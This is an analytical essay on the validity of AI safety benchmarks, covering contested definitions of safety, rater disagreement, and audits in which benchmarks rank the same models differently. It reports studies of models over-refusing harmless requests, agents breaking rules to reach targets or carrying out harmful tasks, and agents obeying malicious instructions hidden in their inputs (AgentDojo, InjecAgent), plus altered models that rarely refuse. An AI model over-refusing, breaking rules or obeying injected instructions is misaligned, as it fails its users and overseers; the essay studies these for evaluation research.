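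Writing this definition involves no programming, so doctors, users and former patients can all help. That is one of Wallach and colleagues' main reasons for separating the definition from the instrument. In their example, people with disabilities might point out that a list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". People with rival conceptions of safety would write different definitions. Someone who cares a lot about users' independence might drop the second indicator, arguing that leaving something out is not advice. Someone concerned with misuse would want to count a reply that helps a user poison a relative. A safety engineer might ask whether the reply left the person worse off than they would have been with whatever other help they could have found, which in the middle of the night could be none.

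The builder then needs raters or a judge model, instructions for them, and a rule for combining their ratings. Psychiatrists may notice signs that others miss. People who have had an eating disorder may know which replies make things worse, and crowdworkers cost less but need more training. Engineers usually make these choices, and outsiders find them hard to inspect. The choices can introduce a rival conception of safety without anyone stating it. If the scorer counts every refusal as safe, a chatbot that tells a starving person "I can't help with that" gets full marks, even though the reply is harmful under the benchmark's definition. An evaluator used to testing for misuse could easily overlook this, because refusing is the right response to a request for poison.

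Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, built a safety benchmark for chatbots' replies to American teenagers who ask about their mental health. Some prompts state the problem outright, while others hint at it, put it into a role-play or reveal it over several messages. A language model rated the replies on five aspects of counselling, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30. Most of the disagreements arose because the expert inferred something that the text did not state. This is a serious weakness in a mental health benchmark because people in distress often don't say directly what is wrong.

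The builder also has to choose the test messages. The chatbot might give harmful replies to 1% of messages that state the danger plainly and 16% of messages that only hint at it. On a test with 400 plain messages and 100 hints, 4% of its replies would be harmful. With 250 of each, the figure would be 8.5%, although the chatbot, the definition and the raters are the same. The builder therefore needs a reason for the mix, such as how often real users hint.

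Some conceptions of safety require a different kind of number. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. They then weighted the failures by severity and by how many teenagers probably use each company's product. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Someone who thinks of safety as a property of a model will compare the failure rates, while someone who agrees with Habli that risk depends on use will want the estimated burden, even though it relies on assumptions about usage and doesn't count actual injuries.

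Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, came with only broad definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding. Some may have thought a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype, and others that it can't. When crowdworkers use different definitions, the score mixes them in unknown proportions.

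### Evidence for a score

Harmful advice is a construct, an attribute that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains two main threats to construct validity named by the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may leave out part of the construct, for example if a test of harmful advice has no messages about eating disorders. Scores may also depend on something other than the construct, for example if raters mark down blunt replies that are medically correct.

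Evidence about content concerns the first threat. The builder asks experts whether the messages and indicators cover the important parts of harmful advice and nothing more. Convergent evidence shows that the scores agree with another good measure of the same construct, such as ratings of the same replies by a panel of doctors. Discriminant evidence shows that the scores don't depend on irrelevant features of the replies, such as politeness or length. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, published in 2026, applied convergent and discriminant validity to 56 AI benchmarks. Predictive evidence links the scores to something outside the test. If chatbots with worse scores also led to more emergency visits among similar users, that would be a good reason to take the scores seriously.

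*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes a medical case in which several of these checks exposed the same mistake. American health systems used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The software estimated need from the cost of care. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. In one system, only 18% of the patients chosen were Black, which was surprising given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs also differed in health.

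Convergent evidence is especially hard to interpret when a concept is contested. If two tests of harmful advice disagree, one may be faulty, or they may define harmful advice differently. Agreement can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a tool that predicts crime from arrest records will probably agree with other tools that use arrest records, even if all of them miss the same crimes.

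### Whether the attribute has to exist

Theorists of measurement disagree about what validity is. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies this definition to AI and accepts the consequence that nobody can measure an attribute that doesn't exist.

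The narrow attribute in our example probably exists. A chatbot has some tendency to leave out urgent help, and a stronger tendency will normally lead to a worse score. The causal condition could still fail if the developer trained the chatbot on the 500 test messages, because its score would improve even if its replies to other messages were as bad as before.

Safety in general is a harder case. Maya and Tom agreed on the facts about two chatbots but weighed the harms differently. If there is no correct way to weigh them, there may be no single attribute of safety for a score to measure. On Borsboom's account, no test of overall safety could then be valid, however carefully built, though tests of narrower attributes could be. But a dispute about safety doesn't prove that no such attribute exists. As Mason argued, one side in an endless dispute may be right. A test based on the right conception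 could then be valid even if its builders could never prove this to everyone.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, says that anyone who bases a claim on test scores should set out the argument from the test responses to the claim, including all its assumptions, so that others can judge how plausible they are. On this account, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, note that this general view is widely held, although Borsboom rejects it. They add that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. For example, a count of harmful replies to medical questions supports a claim about such replies much better than a claim that the system is ready for patients.

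Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with the assumptions A, imply the inference I. For the chatbot, the measurement might be that 4% of its test replies were harmful, and the inference that a school can let pupils use it unsupervised. The school would have to assume at least that its pupils write messages like those in the test, that the definition covers the harms it ought to care about, and that 4% is low enough. It can check the first assumption by collecting data. Conceptions of safety differ on the other two, and writing them down lets a parent reject them without finding fault with the test. If an assumption is weak, Freiesleben and Zezulka advise narrowing the inference and checking again. For example, the school might decide that pupils can use the chatbot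 for homework but not for personal problems.

On Kane's account, a construct can be contested as long as the claim specifies which conception it relies on. This works when benchmark builders are honest, but it doesn't stop a company from exploiting the word "safety" in a benchmark's name.

The distinction between uses also explains why people who argue about benchmarks often misunderstand each other. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes using a score as a compass, to see whether a model is improving, from using it as a certificate that a system is ready. When researchers built a new test for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but their ranking hardly changed. The old scores had been a good compass even though the absolute numbers were unreliable. With a contested concept, however, people may disagree about what counts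 as improvement. If a new version of the chatbot refuses twice as many questions about medication, someone worried about misuse may see progress, while a doctor may think it has got worse.

Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two accounts complementary, because Borsboom's is about what validity is and Kane's is about how to justify an inference from a score. Both lead to much the same advice for safety benchmarks, which is to claim validity for something narrower than safety. Kane's account gives a benchmark builder more to do, but Borsboom's raises the question of whether any stable tendency in the model produces the score, which is easy to skip when listing a score's uses.

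### The precedent of fairness

Researchers have already had a long argument of this kind about fairness. It concerned COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the software was fair because Black and white defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend.

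Both findings can be true at once, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 50 out of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. In both groups the software flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 75% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 40 people, 30 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 who will not reoffend, or 20%. In the second group it flags 16 people, 12 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 4 of the 80 who will not reoffend, or 5%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group, the kind of unfairness Angwin found. Researchers have proved that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

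Jacobs and Wallach conclude that people who seemed to be arguing about formulas were arguing about what fairness is. One side thought a score should mean the same for everybody, and the other thought no group should suffer more from the software's mistakes. The choice between these views is one of values, and presenting it as mathematics made it harder for defendants to take part. Other complaints about COMPAS are about the instrument itself. On either view of fairness, it is a problem that COMPAS treats a new arrest within two years as reoffending, because this includes false arrests and misses crimes that never lead to an arrest.

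Jacobs and Wallach call fairness essentially contested, meaning that it has several context-dependent and sometimes conflicting meanings. Gallie's definition requires much more, but their argument doesn't depend on his other conditions. A formula can contain an unstated choice of values whether or not the dispute about the concept is endless, so the argument also applies to safe AI. Jacobs and Wallach also report that researchers in some measurement traditions refuse to assess a test's content until everyone shares one understanding of the construct. Because people want to measure contested concepts anyway, Jacobs and Wallach prefer to require only that the test's builder state which understanding it uses.

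### How often builders define their terms

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often builders do this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for ones that introduced a benchmark for language models. They used keywords to narrow the set to 2,189 papers, then a language model to narrow it to 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these, kept 445 and recorded how each benchmark's builders had defined, tested and scored what they set out to measure.

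In 78.2% of the papers, the builders had defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, and gave "harmlessness" as an example of a concept with a contested definition. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that more than half of the benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Branford and Kraft worry that people who use the scores to decide which models to develop and deploy will forget that somebody chose the labels behind them.

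About 36 of the 445 benchmarks were about alignment, the category closest to safety, so these percentages mostly describe benchmarks on other topics. Deciding whether a definition is contested also requires judgement. When pairs of reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Yu and colleagues reviewed only safety benchmarks, 210 in total, selected using Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety. One of them coded the benchmarks and another checked every decision. They ask readers to treat the counts as indicating trends.

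| What Yu and colleagues counted | Share of 210 safety benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Builders explicitly based definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 38% |
| The test used isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply | 68% |
| Builders relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 79% |
| Builders acknowledged some source of uncertainty | 94% |

The figure for single exchanges matters a lot for harmful advice. Someone who has stopped eating may not mention it until their fifth message, after four about being tired at work. A test with one prompt and one reply can't show whether the chatbot's response would address it.

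Basing a definition on an outside standard tells readers whose definition it is, but doesn't make it a good one. AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues credit for doing this well, takes its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, so companies have helped write the standard for judging models.

The 94% figure doesn't show how many benchmark builders told readers that their raters had disagreed. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the share of benchmarks whose builders disclosed uncertainty about their labels. But Yu and colleagues also counted other kinds of uncertainty, such as a model giving different replies to the same prompt, and most builders addressed uncertainty in a disclaimer.

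### When raters disagree

Li and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks and found two attitudes to disagreement among raters. Some saw it as a fault to remove. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. His team held training sessions and group discussions, then several rounds of rating, to bring the raters closer to agreement. Another developer thought disagreement was natural, because stereotypes differ around the world, and wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views.

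The interviews covered five people, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so they can show that both attitudes exist but not how common they are. They also suggest that definitions rarely change once a benchmark is released. Several developers expected the meaning of safety to shift over time, but only one regularly updated his benchmark. Those in industry said they relied on internal testing instead of published benchmarks.

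Raters disagree for different reasons, so it can be right to treat a disagreement as an error or as a real difference of opinion. If a psychiatrist overlooks the sentence about not eating, she has made a mistake, and training may prevent the next one. But two psychiatrists who have both read it may disagree about whether the chatbot should send the person to hospital at once or keep them talking first, and more careful reading won't settle that. A group discussion might produce agreement, but perhaps only because one of them is more senior. A benchmark builder can partly separate the two cases by asking raters for their reasons, pointing out anything they missed and letting them rate again. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about what counts as harmful advice.

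Ratings also differ systematically between groups, which suggests that disagreement isn't just carelessness. Yu and colleagues discuss a study in which men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in them than liberal and white participants did. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that the differences depend on the subject as well as the rater. How heavily people weighed harm to children varied with their race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation. People who put authority and power ahead of benevolence reacted more strongly to sexual content but less strongly to unfairness.

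*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares the rules that best describe how different demographic groups judge a model's replies. It finds that the groups differ on whether a model should refuse, gently redirect the user or give practical advice when the stakes are high. Rules specific to one group tended to apply to the replies on which groups disagreed. The paper does not claim that group membership causes these views, and age, education or experience of illness might explain some of the differences.

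The wording of the question can also hide what people disagree about. *SimBench* (2025) describes DICES-990, a dataset in which 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations with a chatbot. One question was whether the last reply was unsafe "for any reason", with violence, unsafe advice, explicit material, bias and misinformation among the examples listed. Two raters who answer yes may have different objections. If one answers yes and the other no, they may have noticed different things or may disagree about whether, say, bias is a safety issue.

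Benchmark builders commonly turn raters' answers into a single label by majority vote, which gives whoever recruits the raters a lot of influence over the label. Suppose 30% of younger raters and 70% of older ones consider a reply harmful. With two younger raters for every older one, 43% of the votes are for "harmful", and the reply counts as safe. With two older raters for every younger one, 57% are, and it counts as harmful. Publishing each group's results separately would avoid this problem.

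Benchmark builders can also define safety locally. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that covers several countries and languages, raters decide whether a reply encourages or enables harm "within the legal and social context" of a particular place. They judge cultural appropriateness separately, so a reply can be rude without being rated harmful. Local definitions remove some of the disagreement between countries but not the disagreement within them. The Indian part had 12 raters, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, which is too few to represent the range of Tamil speakers' views on harmful advice.

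## What tests of safety benchmarks have found

When researchers run different safety benchmarks on the same models, the results often disagree. One benchmark may be a poor instrument, or the builders may hold rival conceptions of safety. The benchmarks may also test clearly different attributes that are both called safety, such as refusing to help with fraud and resisting a hacker's hidden instructions. Low agreement fits all three explanations, so on its own it can't show that safety is a contested concept.

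### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the scorers from all five, making 25 combinations. All five builders had taken their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect similar results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell gave the prompts to 13 open models and applied every scorer to the replies. Each model answered each prompt only once, so any difference between two scorers' results on the same set of replies comes from the scorers.

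Four of the models were widely used general-purpose ones, three were "abliterated" versions (altered so that they rarely refuse), and six were models that other developers had trained further, some for finance or medicine. The results for prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark were as follows.

| Scorer taken from | What makes a reply unsafe | Share of replies marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
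| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | It scores 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of complying against policy | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 0.12 |

The figure of 0.97 suggests that the ForbiddenQuestions scorer is a poor measure. It uses a small, older judge model, and it marked nearly everything as unsafe on the other prompt sets too. A test that gives almost every model the same bad score is useless for comparing them, whichever conception of safety one holds.

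The gap between the other four scorers is harder to attribute to error. A reply that describes in general terms how phishing works could raise an ethical concern without containing any specific harmful detail. Someone who worries mainly about criminals would probably call it unsafe only if it included usable details, while someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't discuss the subject so freely would not need them. These could be rival conceptions of safety. But the scorers also differ in their judge models, examples and scales, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not separate these effects, so some of the gap may still be error.

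Changing the scorer generally moved the results more than changing the prompts. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. But the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Gemma 2, a general model, ranked among the three safest under every combination of scorer and prompt set, and two of the abliterated models always ranked among the four least safe. A finance model in the middle of the rankings moved across nine places.

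### Fraud and privacy

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then asked whether the benchmarks agree about particular harms. They used the multitrait-multimethod comparison, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Suppose a school measures its pupils' ability in maths and French, using both a written exam and teachers' ratings for each subject. If the maths exam measures ability in maths, its marks should agree with the teachers' maths ratings, and more closely than they agree with the French exam marks. If the marks from the two exams agree more closely with each other, they may mostly reflect how good pupils are at exams.

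Here the harms correspond to the school subjects, and the benchmarks to the exam and the ratings. The figures below are average correlations between model rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
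| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

A benchmark's results on other harms predict its privacy ranking better than another benchmark's privacy results do. The reverse is true for fraud and three more of the ten harms, but only by a small margin.

The high figure for fraud is weaker evidence than it looks. A correlation of 0.813 between different harms means that models that helped with fraud mostly helped with everything else too, which is unsurprising in a sample that includes three models altered to comply with almost any request. The benchmarks may therefore give similar results for fraud because they all detect a general willingness to comply, not because each measures fraud well. With 13 models, a margin of 0.029 could also easily be due to chance.

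The low figure for privacy has several possible causes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. In some, the user asked how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information, and scorers differed over whether explaining this made a reply unsafe. In others, the user asked how "I could" get someone's personal details by phone, and scorers differed over whether to go by the user's stated intention or by how useful the reply was. Reasonable people could disagree on both questions. But in a third group, the user asked how a person might react to having their travel history collected without consent, and it is hard to see how an answer to that could hurt anyone. A benchmark that marks such answers as unsafe is a bad test of privacy on nearly any definition.

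Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched the categories by name, so categories called "privacy" in two different benchmarks may contain quite different prompts. They treat the comparison as exploratory. It shows that "privacy" doesn't yet name one measurable thing across these benchmarks, and it gives a few examples of disagreements that better instruments might not remove.

### Whether refusal is one attribute

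*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined a narrower concept than safety. It asked whether a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is a single attribute. It started from Borsboom's view that a test can only measure an attribute that exists, and used the published results of HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard.

Four of the leaderboard's five sets of prompts test something like refusal. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. This problem is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had largely stopped distinguishing between the best models. The fourth set, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, so Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 of its prompts. Of these prompts, 199 are direct harmful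 requests, 99 put the request inside a longer text, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted material.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates better models from worse ones. If this is right, a model with a higher θ is more likely to pass every prompt. Now suppose one model refuses to explain bomb-making but reproduces whole chapters of novels, and another does the reverse. No single θ can describe both. The formula can describe them if each model has one ability for dangerous requests and another for copyright.

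Stewart and colleagues fitted different versions of the formula to four-fifths of the results and tested how well each predicted the rest, repeating this with five different splits of the data. They measured log-loss, which is lower when a prediction gives a higher probability to what actually happened. The best version with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with three abilities, one for each type of prompt, reached 0.258, and a version with seven, one for each subject such as cybercrime or misinformation, reached 0.255. The geometric average of the probability given to the actual result was about 72% with one ability and about 77% with three or seven.

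One ability is therefore too few, but the data don't show which number is right. When the computer chose the groupings itself, versions with two to ten abilities did about equally well. Stewart and colleagues prefer three abilities because that version is simpler than the one with seven and predicts almost as well.

The copyright prompts stand apart most clearly. Performance on them correlated at 0.451 with performance on the direct requests and at 0.603 with performance on the embedded requests, while those two correlated with each other at 0.785. Stewart and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised that text in training. When they removed the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted better than one in all five splits, but the gain was small, from 0.293 to 0.278.

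Several distinct attributes explain this better than a contested concept does. A benchmark can report both whether a model withholds the text of a novel and whether it withholds a bomb recipe, so nobody needs to argue over which is the true meaning of refusal. People may still disagree about whether copyright belongs in a safety benchmark, and they can't use the statistics to settle that.

Combining the attributes can also create differences between developers that are hard to interpret. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, matching models that had the same overall ability to refuse. If refusal were one attribute, matched models should have done equally well on each prompt whoever built them, but on 13 prompts they didn't. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on direct, embedded and copyright requests, only one prompt still showed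 a difference between the developers.

One explanation is that two models reached the same total in different ways, such as one being better on copyright and the other on embedded requests. Stewart and colleagues warn that there are other possible explanations. They estimated each narrower ability from the same prompts they were checking, which can hide a real difference between the companies. Models from the same company also resemble each other, so 21 models provide less evidence than 21 independent examples would.

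In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula with a single ability to six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. It reproduced the ranking by ordinary scores almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.97. That makes it useful for making benchmarks more efficient, which was their aim. The result is compatible with the benchmarks measuring several attributes, though it may seem to show only one. A single number can reproduce the ranking of decathletes by total points even though sprinting and putting the shot are different abilities.

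The HarmBench result also depends on how HELM Safety scores replies. Two language models rated each reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave it full marks. They did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scorer.

### Agents that refuse and agents that are easily fooled

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four safety tests for agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email, files or web browsers to carry out tasks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a target.

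Li and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how similarly the tests ranked the models. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages about 0.25 for four random rankings. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10. Random rankings would produce at least that much agreement 94% of the time.

Grok 4.20 had the worst AgentHarm score, 0.74 where 0 is best, and broke the most rules, but it resisted hidden instructions on AgentDojo better than any other model. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest rules and did well on AgentHarm, but every AgentDojo attack against it succeeded.

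This can happen because safety tests can measure different qualities. A bank clerk may be too honest to steal and still hand over money to anyone with a convincing forged letter, so a manager has to check honesty and alertness separately. Li and colleagues also found that the models ranked in much the same order in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92. AgentDojo therefore seems to measure something stable, even though the other tests don't measure the same thing.

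Differences in the attributes being measured can't explain all of the disagreement, though. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are both supposed to measure resistance to hidden instructions, so they should agree. Yet attacks on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Ten of the 11 models with complete results had a perfect score on InjecAgent, and attacks on the other succeeded only 2% of the time, so the test can hardly agree with any ranking. AgentHarm had a milder form of the same problem, because most models were separated by only a few tasks out of 50. InjecAgent and AgentHarm were poorly suited to ranking these models, and they probably make the four tests look less related than the underlying attributes are.

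Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, repeated the exercise with up to 22 slightly older models, and their results show how misleading a small sample can be. They included R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents have done and says which were unsafe. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off, as models that were better at recognising harmless records were worse at avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

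Even the result for 18 models is uncertain, since leaving out one company's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. The same caution applies to Kendall's W, which was calculated from 11 models, and to the crossed evaluation, which covered 13.

R-Judge also has a fault that has nothing to do with anyone's conception of safety. Its main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of records marked unsafe that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

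F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This program would score higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers, although it can't tell a safe record from an unsafe one and all five models can, at least to some extent. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results for safe and unsafe records separately.

Two of the tests Wang and colleagues studied did agree. Models that avoided harmful tasks on AgentHarm also tended to refuse forbidden requests made with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. The uncertainty is large, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but this is some evidence that different tests can detect a model's willingness to help with harm.

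### Whether safety scores track capability

A safety score might also mostly reflect how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to check this. The researchers combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on various safety benchmarks.

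The correlation with capability was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. It was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates how well a reply would please a user. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. More capable models tended to do worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer (−66.8%), and on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias (−37.3%).

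Ren and colleagues worried about "safetywashing", in which a company presents an improvement in general capability as progress on safety. A developer that trains a larger model can expect a better TruthfulQA score without having done any safety work. They also pointed out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test of something irrelevant to safety, such as the length of a model's name, might also have no correlation with capability.

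A high correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark fails to measure safety. A chatbot that knows more medicine will recommend fewer dangerous doses, and on Habli's definition that makes it safer. Ren and colleagues instead define AI safety research by goals that are separable from general progress in capability. Their definition makes sense for a funder who wants to pay for work that wouldn't happen anyway, but a hospital has no reason to care whether a tool is safe because of special safety training or because of its general capability. So people can agree on all the study's results and still disagree about whether TruthfulQA is a safety benchmark, because they define safety differently or measure it for different purposes.

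The models in that study are now old, and later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation can depend on the scoring formula. They scored the same R-Judge answers from 20 models in two ways. The correlation with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when they counted only the safe ones.

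A model can also look safe because it isn't capable enough to do damage. AgentHarm gives a good score to an agent that tries to carry out a harmful task and fails. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, had the best AgentHarm score. Li and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The reason an agent fails may not matter to someone deciding whether to use it today, but it should matter a lot to anyone trying to predict what its successor will do.

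### Fifty-six benchmarks on 53 models

The broadest audit so far is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which covers 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. It tested 53 models and dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or depended too much on whether models followed formatting instructions. It then grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal.

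Capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. On average, the correlation between benchmarks that shared a label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. This gap was larger among models released since October 2024 than among earlier ones, so older models don't account for it.

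This is partly because the labels are broad. "Refusal" covers requests in different styles and about different harms, and Stewart and colleagues found that these are partly separate even within one benchmark. They warn that weak correlations may arise because the concept has many dimensions, and shouldn't count as proof that a benchmark is badly constructed.

Some benchmarks seem to be badly constructed, or at least badly named. BBQ's accuracy score is supposed to measure bias, but models' rankings on it were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy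 as their only measure of bias.

The form of a test also strongly affected the results. Benchmarks that used the same type of scoring, such as a judge model reading free replies, tended to rank models similarly even when they were meant to measure different things. When the two influences were separated statistically, a shared scoring format had about twice the effect of a shared concept. Results for bias against women and bias against ethnic minorities within one benchmark were much closer than results for the same kind of bias in two benchmarks. In terms of Campbell and Fiske's comparison, pupils' marks would depend more on the exam than on the subject.

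In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, the share of good answers rose by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy. Because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, Gringras attributes the gap to the whole measuring procedure and doesn't conclude that the models became safer.

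In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have perfect scores, but only because their developers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Whether that is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A researcher can't use these scores to find out what the models themselves have learned, but a customer who will only use the filtered service may reasonably think they are right.

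Refusal is the clearest candidate for a real conflict between conceptions of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers have usually treated a safe reply to a harmful question as a refusal, but some now also require the reply to be helpful, for instance by explaining why the model won't comply. Other benchmarks test for over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request. In the audit, models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. Training a model to be more cautious will therefore probably improve its results on refusal and worsen them on over-refusal.

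Nobody disputes that these are two measurements, and people disagree only when they have to say which of two models is safer overall. The correlation shows that developers often face this choice, but it can't show whether the choice has a right answer.

### What contestedness would look like in the data

Researchers could test the three explanations against each other by building four privacy benchmarks and ranking the same models on each. Some people might think a reply violates privacy only if it helps someone obtain another person's information. Others might think a reply also violates privacy if it treats spying on a partner as normal, even if it gives no practical help. Two independent teams could each build a benchmark for the first definition, and two more could do so for the second, with each team using its own prompts and scorer.

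If teams working from the same definition got unrelated results, at least one would have a poor instrument, and nobody could conclude much about the concept. If they agreed closely, say at 0.8, while teams with different definitions agreed only at 0.3, the disagreement would come from the definitions. None of the audits makes both comparisons. The crossed evaluation comes closest, but each of its scorers combines a definition with a particular judge model and scale.

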